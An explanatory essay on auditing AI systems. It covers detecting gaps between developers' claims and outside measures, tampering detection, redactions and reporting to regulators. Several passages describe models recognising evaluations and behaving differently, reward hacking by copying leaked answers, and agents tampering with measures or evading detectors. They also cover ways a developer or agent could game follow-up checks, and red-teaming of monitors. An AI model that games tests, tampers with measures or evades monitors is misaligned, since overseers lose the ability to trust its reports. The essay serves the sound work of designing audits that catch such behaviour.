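The project asked Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe it independently. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. He argued that Meta's systems are so complicated that outsiders may not know what to ask about, and that the company has no clear incentive to tell them everything. The academics could therefore be free to write what they liked and still miss something important.

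Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers could misunderstand the results. Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the group meant to have the normal algorithm did not have it for the whole period. The researchers found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by about a quarter after the changes.

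The inside and outside figures measure different things. Guess and colleagues compared two groups of users over the same months, whereas Bagchi and colleagues compared Facebook's users before and after the changes. Both figures can be right. The experiment's estimate of the effect of a chronological feed may be correct for late 2020 but poor for an ordinary month.

To illustrate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the ordinary algorithm would have shown users 100 posts from untrustworthy sources, and the emergency changes cut that to 75. A chronological feed with two-thirds more than that would show 125, which is 67% more than the changed algorithm but only 25% more than the ordinary one. The real correction could be smaller, because the changes covered only part of the experiment. They could also have affected what people shared, and so what appeared in the chronological feed.

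The objection applies to the finding about political attitudes too. If the emergency changes made the algorithm less harmful for a few weeks, there was less harm for a chronological feed to prevent. The experiment is less reassuring about the ordinary algorithm than Meta's summary suggested, although Bagchi and colleagues did not show that this algorithm polarises people.

Guess and colleagues stood by their study. Their paper had warned that the results might have been different at another time, and random assignment still made the comparison fair for the period it covered. Meta had announced temporary measures against election misinformation in November 2020, so it had not kept their existence secret. These are good answers to a charge of concealment, but weaker answers to the complaint that readers would take the results as findings about Facebook's usual algorithm, because few people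 reading about the experiment in 2023 would have remembered an announcement from election week. Bagchi and colleagues published their objection more than a year after the original paper and nearly four years after the election.

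## How can a divergence be detected?

In most of those cases, outsiders compared two figures after publication and then had to work out whether both described the same thing. An auditor can avoid much of that difficulty by planning the comparison before anyone has a result. A divergence is a gap between an internal figure and an external measure of the same quantity that is larger than chance and an agreed tolerance would allow.

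### Agreeing on the terms

The auditor starts with the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. Suppose the developer of the invented customer-service agent advertises that it resolves 92% of complaints. The log behind this figure shows only that the agent marked those complaints as resolved. The developer and the auditor might agree that a complaint is resolved if the fault was gone a week after the chat without the customer having to report it again. They would then treat the agent's label as its judgment of whether the complaint met that definition.

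Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies start in a similar way, by trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Only a precise claim can be falsified. If the developer had said only that the agent "helps customers", phone calls could not have proved the claim wrong.

The two sides also agree on how large a gap they will accept, say 5 percentage points, since some customers will misremember or misunderstand the question. The tolerance affects how many cases the auditor needs. If the two measures disagree on about a quarter of complaints, a sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. That sample would almost certainly show that a true gap of 15 points exceeds the tolerance, but would usually fail to show this for a true gap of 8 points. Halving the margin of error would take 1,600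 cases.

A customer can put such terms in a contract. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* recommends that US federal agencies demand evidence with the AI systems they buy, showing which constraints were checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. The broadband company could ask the same of its supplier.

### Drawing and comparing the cases

The auditor, rather than the developer, draws the cases at random. The broadband company's own chat and phone records would be a better source than a list of registered complaints, which omits customers who gave up before the agent registered their complaint.

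A record can be genuine and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the monitoring tool had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. Nobody had altered these records, so a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

Someone independent of the developer then rings the customers, much as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The callers shouldn't know how the agent labelled each complaint, in case that affects how they interpret a vague answer. Suppose the 400 complaints come out like this:

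| | Follow-up: resolved | Follow-up: not resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: resolved | 276 | 92 | 368 |
| Agent: not resolved | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 284 | 116 | 400 |

The agent's figure is 92% and the follow-up figure is 71%. The 21-point gap comes entirely from complaints on which the two disagree. Of these, 92 are resolved only according to the agent (b) and 8 only according to the follow-up (c), which gives (92 − 8)/400 = 21%.

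To find how much of this could be chance, give each complaint a score of +1 if only the agent says yes, −1 if only the follow-up does, and 0 if they agree. The gap is the average score, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(100 − 84²/400)/400 ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 16.6 to 25.4 points. All of it lies above the tolerance of 5, so this is a divergence.

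Measuring the same complaints both ways is better than giving each measure its own sample. Two separate samples of 400 would have a larger standard error, about 2.6 points, and couldn't show which complaints got different results from the two measures.

The two measures agree on 300 of the 400 complaints, or 75%. Two scorers who said yes as often as these measures do, but without reading any of the complaints, would agree about 68% of the time, so the 75% is less reassuring than the developer might make it sound.

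In practice, some customers won't answer the phone. Suppose the auditor had to draw 500 complaints to reach 400 customers, and the agent had marked 92 of the 100 unreached customers' complaints as resolved. The gap would be 15.2 points if all 100 of those faults were gone and 35.2 points if none were. Even in the best case for the developer, the gap is well above the tolerance after allowing for sampling error.

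### When the totals match

Suppose instead that the agent wrongly marks 50 complaints as resolved and wrongly leaves another 50 open. The errors cancel, so its total matches the follow-up even though it has mislabelled a quarter of the complaints. The broadband company would leave 50 customers with a fault and send engineers to 50 homes that no longer need one. If most of the customers left with a fault live in villages and most of the unnecessary visits are in cities, a correct national total would hide a serious problem for the villages.

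A similar problem appears in the web-monitoring company's data. Of the 298 pages that changed between visits, 294 kept the same length, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change.

### Finding the cause

The auditor next looks for where the gap is concentrated. Suppose the customer stopped replying in 120 of the 400 chats. In that group, 74 complaints are marked resolved only by the agent and 2 only in the follow-up, a gap of 60 points. Among the other 280 complaints, the numbers are 18 and 6, a gap of about 4 points. This suggests that the agent counts a complaint as resolved when the customer stops replying. The auditor should confirm the pattern on a fresh sample, because dividing the data in 20 different ways will probably produce a striking pattern by chance.

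The gap doesn't show which measure is wrong. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that when an AI agent fails a test, the task may have been ambiguous or the test software broken. The follow-up can also mislead, because a customer might blame the broadband for a slow laptop, or describe a new fault that began after the agent fixed the old one.

An engineer could provide a third measure by testing the lines of 50 customers chosen at random from the 92. If 45 lines are still faulty, the agent is probably wrong about most of these complaints. If only 5 are, the callers' questions probably need rewriting. The engineer should also test some of the lines that both measures count as fixed, because the agent and the customer can make the same mistake.

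The developer's code could then show whether a rule marks silent chats as resolved. If one does, the developer could estimate how much of the gap it explains by switching it off in a random half of chats and comparing the gap in the two halves.

This procedure works only for a quantity that breaks down into cases. Nobody can draw 400 examples of Anthropic's overall research speed, but the procedure suits Claude's share of that research much better, because Anthropic calculated the share from separate tasks.

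### Making the test harder to beat

*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) reports direct evidence that leading models can tell when they are being evaluated and for what purpose. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can do this and can also deceive could seem harmless in tests and then act differently in use. Follow-up calls avoid much of this problem because the auditor chooses an ordinary chat after the agent has finished it, so the agent has no test to recognise.

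The developer can still adapt to a measure it knows about. If the calls always come a week after the chat, the agent might message every customer the day before the call with a temporary fix. The auditor could vary the date or keep a second metric secret, such as how many customers cancel within three months. Brundage and colleagues also want audit criteria protected against gaming. But the definition of a resolved complaint should stay public, because it is unfair to judge a developer by a definition it has never seen. The auditor should lodge the secret metric with someone else in advance. Otherwise it could later pick whichever metric gave the most dramatic result.

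Logs that neither the developer nor the AI system can edit give better evidence than the system's own account. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking in tests of AI agents. In one task, an agent that worked from the supplied data and an agent that copied leaked answers received the same full score. Using records kept by the software that ran the tests, the paper's method was 96% accurate in determining whether an agent had cheated, compared with 36% for a detector that used only the transcript.

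The researchers also found a limit to such records, because an agent can obey every technical restriction and still exploit a poor definition of success. A log that nobody can edit could prove that the customer-service agent closed a chat at 10.42, but not that the customer's connection worked.

A second outside team can reveal mistakes in the first team's measure. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), researchers and evaluators ask AI companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. Two teams that use the same customer list and questions would mostly repeat each other's mistakes, so they should use different methods.

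The test also needs repeating after updates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. If the customer-service agent's gap rose from 21 points to 25 in a new version, measured on another sample of 400, the rise could easily be chance, because the difference between two such results has a margin of error of about 6 points.

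### Grading independence

To save money, the auditor might have an AI model read the transcripts instead of calling customers. Whether the test still works then depends on how often that model makes the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit three grades for independence, each from 0 to 3, and the lowest is the grade for the whole audit.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | What the evidence consists of |
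|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records that would reveal later changes |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has a right of access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

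If the auditor can't find out which model the audited system uses, the grade for shared components can be no higher than 1. A named person, never an AI system, must give the final opinion.

The grades for shared components reflect how strongly the audited system's misses correlate with those of the auditor's AI. If each misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44, both miss about 5% of faults, so the auditor's AI catches only about half of what the audited system missed. If their misses were uncorrelated, it would catch 90%.

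At the same correlation, five AI reviewers average out their errors about as well as 1.8 independent ones. How many faults a whole panel will miss also depends on why the errors are correlated. If some faults fool every reviewer, nine reviewers would all miss the same 4.6% of faults, but if faults simply vary in difficulty, they might all miss only 0.9%. Both explanations fit the same results for pairs of reviewers, so researchers would have to test larger panels to tell which is right.

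Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a reviewer using the audited system's own model would catch about 10% of the faults the system had missed. If all 92 disputed complaints are real mistakes, such a reviewer would flag only about nine of them. With the other 8 disagreements unchanged, the measured gap would fall from 21 points to less than one, and the agent would pass.

Their calculations also suggest that changing the model can matter more than hiring an outsider. For the type of fault it handles worst, an outside firm using the audited system's own model finds and reports 8.9% of missed faults. An internal team with different models and stronger records reports 51.6%. But Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs instead of measuring them, including the assumption that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. The auditors in Gujarat had plenty of reason to stay silent, and if the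 internal team reported only 10% of what it found, its result would drop to about 8.6%, no better than the outside firm's. The calculations are therefore more useful for showing how an audit can fail than for choosing a safeguard.

But better auditors can't make up for poor records. In the same model, an auditor that has only the operator's logs detects none of the cases in which the operator has rewritten them, even if a regulator appointed the auditor and it uses entirely different AI.

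### Detecting tampering

Comparing measures can also reveal measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the hardest case, where every measure indicates that the desired outcome happened. It calls such a case a real positive if the outcome did happen and a fake positive if it didn't. The task is to tell the two apart without knowing the true outcome in the suspect cases.

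The method starts from a trusted set of simple cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. In the wider, untrusted set, tampering sometimes happens, but nobody knows in which cases. For the customer-service agent, the trusted set might be complaints where an engineer visited and saw the connection working.

One of their methods uses disagreement between measures to detect tampering. A system that tampers with three measures will sometimes succeed with only one or two, which leaves the measures inconsistent. The researchers trained a detector on a language model's internal activity as it processed such cases, then looked for similar activity in cases where all the measures agreed. Another method looks for positive cases that seem unlike the trusted ones.

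The researchers tested these ideas on four collections of text and code. One contained stories in which an AI system had to reach a profit target, and an auditor checked the result by looking at the bank's website, ringing the bank and analysing transactions. In some stories, the AI system planned to deceive the auditor instead of making the money. The best methods beat simple alternatives on three of the four collections, but not on the one about whether computer programs were correct. No method did as well as a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers built the discrepancies themselves, so the experiments couldn't show whether the methods would catch a system that had learned to tamper during training.

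Later work has not produced a detector that works everywhere. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, also looked for unusual internal activity. Their detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. The researchers thought the approach might suit low-stakes uses but would need to improve for high-stakes ones. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) provides 517 artificial, human-verified records of AI agents at work. They are used to test whether a model can detect cheating by comparing several runs, which gives it some idea of what normal work looks like.

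An alarm from any of these detectors is a reason to investigate, but the inconsistency may turn out to be an ordinary fault in one of the measures. Auditors can conclude even less from the absence of an alarm, particularly if the developer has trained the AI system against the detector. In Uesato and colleagues' apple-gathering experiment, an agent trained against a detector learned to tamper without setting it off.

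### Access and evidence

Embedding evaluators inside AI companies should make many of these checks easier. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face supports the title's warning. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators worked inside OpenAI but could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said there were no good approaches for understanding the activity and aims of AI agents working together. Longer access would have helped more with the investigators' restricted access to the model and data than with the lack of good approaches.

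Even evaluators with excellent access may learn little about ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that testing several interacting agents rather than one model introduces more sources of variation.

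But some evidence can't be obtained without access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities during this pilot. An outsider with only the finished model could hardly have tested those monitors. Apollo Research makes the same argument about problems that arise early in a model's development.

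Access determines which evidence an evaluator can collect, but it isn't itself evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the two as separate questions, since an auditor may be free to read every file in a company and still be unable to tell whether someone altered them. An evaluator working in the customer-service developer's office would learn little by rescoring chats that the developer had picked. The auditor found the 21-point gap from outside that office, using the broadband company's records and a telephone. But the auditor would need the developer's cooperation to find the rule that counts silence as success and to switch it off for half the chats.

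## How should a divergence be reported, and who may withhold it?

When an auditor measures a gap, customers and regulators need a report they can check. If the auditor of the invented customer-service agent reported only that the agent "overstates its results", readers would not know by how much, under which definition, or whether the developer disagreed.

### What to put in the report

A useful report on that agent could fit on one page:

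| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer advertises that the agent resolves 92% of complaints |
| Both figures | 92% by the agent's label and 71% by follow-up call, for the same 400 complaints |
| Both definitions | The agent marked the complaint as resolved; the fault was gone a week later and the customer had not needed to report it again |
| Uncertainty | A gap of 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.6 to 25.4 and an agreed tolerance of 5 |
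| Suspected cause | The agent seems to treat customers who stop replying as satisfied |
| What the auditor did not see | The agent's code, and the outcomes for 100 customers who did not answer the phone |
| Developer's reply | Some customers blamed the broadband for slow laptops |
| Correction | The developer will withdraw the 92% figure and publish a new one by a set date |

The developer should see a draft because auditors make mistakes, but the developer shouldn't be able to delay publication by failing to answer. METR sent developers a draft of its Frontier Risk Report a week before the planned publication date. METR presented this as notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

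Leaving out the uncertainty can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. For example, in its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was also just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

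METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" places the figure below a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy.

### Qualified opinions and restatements

Financial auditors have standard ways to report a problem. They give a clean opinion if a company's accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Otherwise, the opinion depends on what went wrong and how far the problem spreads:

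| | Problem confined to part of the accounts | Problem affecting the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor can accept a company's accounts except for a named problem (a qualified opinion), reject them (an adverse opinion), or decline to give a view (a disclaimer). An auditor of an AI system could use the same distinctions. If the customer-service agent's count of resolved complaints were wrong but its figures for refunds and engineer visits were sound, a qualified opinion would fit. If the developer had supplied only chats it had picked itself, the auditor should issue a disclaimer.

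In its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It was reassured by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A simple pass would have hidden METR's reservations about Anthropic's evidence, so an AI auditor should give separate verdicts on a conclusion and on the evidence offered for it.

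Auditors' opinions matter more in finance because a regulator acts on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally refuses accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so companies have a strong reason to fix the problem before filing. Nobody has comparable power to reject an AI developer's risk report.

A company that discovers a material error in its published accounts issues a restatement, which gives corrected figures and explains what changed. American public companies must normally warn investors within four business days of concluding that they should no longer rely on the old accounts. By contrast, the developer of the customer-service agent could change 92% to 71% on its website overnight, and the broadband company, which bought the agent because of the first figure, might never notice. A correction should therefore keep the old figure visible beside the new one,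 with a date and a reason, and the developer should send it to customers who relied on the original.

METR applied a similar idea to its own work in May 2026, when it published two reviews of the February section, one of the text it had originally received and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that readers use the original review. Both reviews included an appendix listing the differences between them, and METR promised another review if changes in Anthropic's final text materially affected its opinions. METR (2026) had already published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March.

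Keeping both versions matters because reviewers and developers influence each other before publication. During a 2025 pilot, Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it both went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged drafts and evidence. Such exchanges should make both documents more accurate, but someone who reads only the final versions can't tell whether the developer corrected a serious mistake or the reviewer softened a fair criticism. In the May case, someone who read only the updated review could easily have missed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

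### Vetoes and redactions

The older terms let Anthropic veto publication of METR's October 2026 review of part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic allowed publication even though the review criticised the company's methods. But readers of a published review cannot know whether the company has blocked others. SecureBio still works under such a veto.

Earlier that month, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. In the story, which CNA carried, a person familiar with Anthropic's negotiations said the company had since become more open.

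Anthropic then gave up its veto over the METR staff working inside the company. It can still require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself.

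Those three categories closely match what Anthropic already withholds from METR. If the full list contains little else, Anthropic should seldom have much to remove, but a broad category for trade secrets would let it remove far more.

METR has published under at least three other sets of terms in 2026, counting the veto. The two without a general veto differ considerably from the new arrangement:

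| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, published after a pilot with four developers | Leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, or redact or anonymise that information | METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| November assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
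| Embedded work at Anthropic | Require redactions in listed categories | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR agrees |

For a developer that expects a bad result, the option to leave a study silently is almost as strong as a veto. Suppose six developers join a study and the two with the worst results withdraw. Readers see four fairly reassuring results and don't know that two developers left. Nothing indicates that anyone left METR's pilot, but the terms would have allowed it. Evaluators could publish the list of participants before they start, so that readers would notice if a company was missing.

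METR acknowledged other compromises in that pilot. It let participants remove several interesting details that supported its main claims without telling readers, because it didn't consider them important enough to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said its need for good working relationships affected some of these decisions. Leaving out weak claims is sensible, but avoiding comparisons makes the report less useful to a customer or regulator trying to decide which developer is more careful.

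OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research bars the company from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is valuable, but OpenAI can still redact an unfavourable finding for another reason, such as security or intellectual property. To hold the company to the promise, someone would have to judge whether the stated reason was the real one. An outside arbitrator who could read the disputed passage would be better placed to judge this than Apollo, which depends on OpenAI for access.

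The agreement is stricter about what employees say, requiring Apollo to have an attestation (a formal confirmation) or independent proof. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning given in a corridor, there may be no document to prove it, and OpenAI has little reason to confirm it. A fairer rule would let Apollo publish the allegation, labelled as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's response, at least when several employees separately gave the same account.

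### METR's rule on trial

METR says in its published approach to risk assessment that it should be able to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. The November assessment was a hard test of this rule because Anthropic redacted heavily.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data it had seen. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that they also limited how precisely METR could give its estimates of the acceleration.

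Following its rule, METR put a notice of the redactions at the top of the public report and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without the notice, readers would have assumed that METR's conclusions rested mainly on the benchmark scores it was allowed to print, and a critic who found a flaw in those scores might have thought it refuted the whole case. With the notice, both supporters and critics could see that they were arguing about only part of the evidence.

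But a notice can't restore the balance of the evidence. Suppose an evaluator finds six pieces of evidence suggesting that the customer-service agent harms customers and four suggesting that it helps them, and the developer redacts five of the six. Readers now see one piece suggesting harm and four suggesting benefit. With a notice that "important evidence is missing", they know not to trust that balance, but they need the evaluator's overall verdict to know which way the missing evidence points.

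When evidence is redacted, outsiders must trust the evaluator's judgement. Ajeya Cotra had argued in September that outside scientists will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should see enough evidence that they don't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. The November report did not meet that standard. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation, METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence, and the redactions did the most damage there because a second opinion would have been most useful.

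METR's rule therefore serves as a warning to readers but doesn't let them check a finding. It also leaves METR to decide which redactions matter. Ten small cuts could together change a reader's view even if METR reasonably judged each one unimportant. Stating roughly how much text a company removed from each section would be a small burden on the company and would give readers some idea of the total.

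### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them more fully in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though the company was still weighing the arguments on both sides.

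Critics answer that the public needs the evidence because so much depends on the conclusion. Brinsa complains that readers "got the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full report without making it public.

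McCandlish's argument is strong for technical details. If Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, a description of the method could help every competitor, including careless ones. The argument is weaker for summary figures, such as a range for how much each cause contributed to the acceleration, because competitors can't work out a method from a percentage. But even a summary could help rivals decide what to investigate, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary.

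Cotra hopes companies will learn from one another's reports, mainly about safety work such as how a company monitors its AI agents. Anthropic could publish much more of this kind of evidence without revealing how it trains models faster.

Anthropic's defence is harder to accept on trust because the company has a stake in the findings, benefited from the secrecy, and decided how much secrecy was necessary. Its stated reason may still be true.

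If Anthropic uses evidence it removed from METR's report in its promised analysis of its research speed, METR should be free to publish the same evidence with its own interpretation. Otherwise Anthropic could release only the parts that suited it.

### Telling regulators

A confidential report to a regulator can protect trade secrets while letting someone outside the company check the evidence. Financial auditing depends on this kind of confidential access. Investors never see most of the auditor's working papers, but the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, can inspect them. AI evaluators have no such overseer, and nobody appointed to represent the public had an automatic right to read METR's 100 pages.

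In the United States, if an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company's management doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports to the board, which must then notify the SEC within one business day. If the board fails to do so, the auditor must send its report directly to the SEC. An AI evaluator could have a similar duty if it finds that a developer has probably crossed a safety threshold and is telling the public otherwise. The duty would have to override any confidentiality agreement, or a developer could use one to prevent the report.

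Reports to regulators can also be faster than public ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. METR needed some of that time to collect evidence and write the review, but a preliminary warning could have reached a regulator sooner, without waiting for a decision on what the public could read.

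Existing laws cover part of this. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, developers may redact the safety documents the law requires them to publish. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules apply to the developer's own documents, so they give outside evaluators no right to publish. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to send the European AI Office a report on each covered model and any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

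### Protecting staff who talk to evaluators

In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The interviews will do little good if employees fear losing their jobs.

That fear became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators, and OpenAI denied that this was the reason. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the company's records and the employees' evidence. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to speak to evaluators.

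Employees who raise concerns with outside evaluators have patchy legal protection. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't name outside evaluators among those recipients. An engineer who reports a concern to the attorney general may therefore be better protected than one who tells an evaluator working alongside them, even though the evaluator might understand it sooner.

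Developers could reduce the problem by promising, in their agreements with evaluators, not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions honestly. They could also let someone outside management review any dismissal that an employee links to such a conversation. The evaluator shouldn't have to tell the company who spoke to it. These promises would also help a developer that dismissed someone for a legitimate reason, because it could cite an independent review instead of asking the public to believe its denial.

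### Do companies act on outside findings?

Companies seem most willing to act when a finding is specific and the problem is easy to fix. OpenAI said it took one business day to fix the two security flaws that the US government's AI testing centre had found in ChatGPT Agent. METR likewise expected Anthropic to correct its miscounted survey answer, but also wanted it to survey more people, offer more detailed answer choices, and report other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress.

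Publicity can also make a difference. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's sex from photographs. The software did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the three companies' error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women, respectively.

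The contrast suggests that naming companies helped, but the researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so we can't tell how much those two had improved on their own. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so the companies might have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. Still, anyone could compare the two sets of results, because the researchers had published the figures and the method for each company. Readers of METR's November report can't yet make that kind of comparison for Anthropic's research speed.
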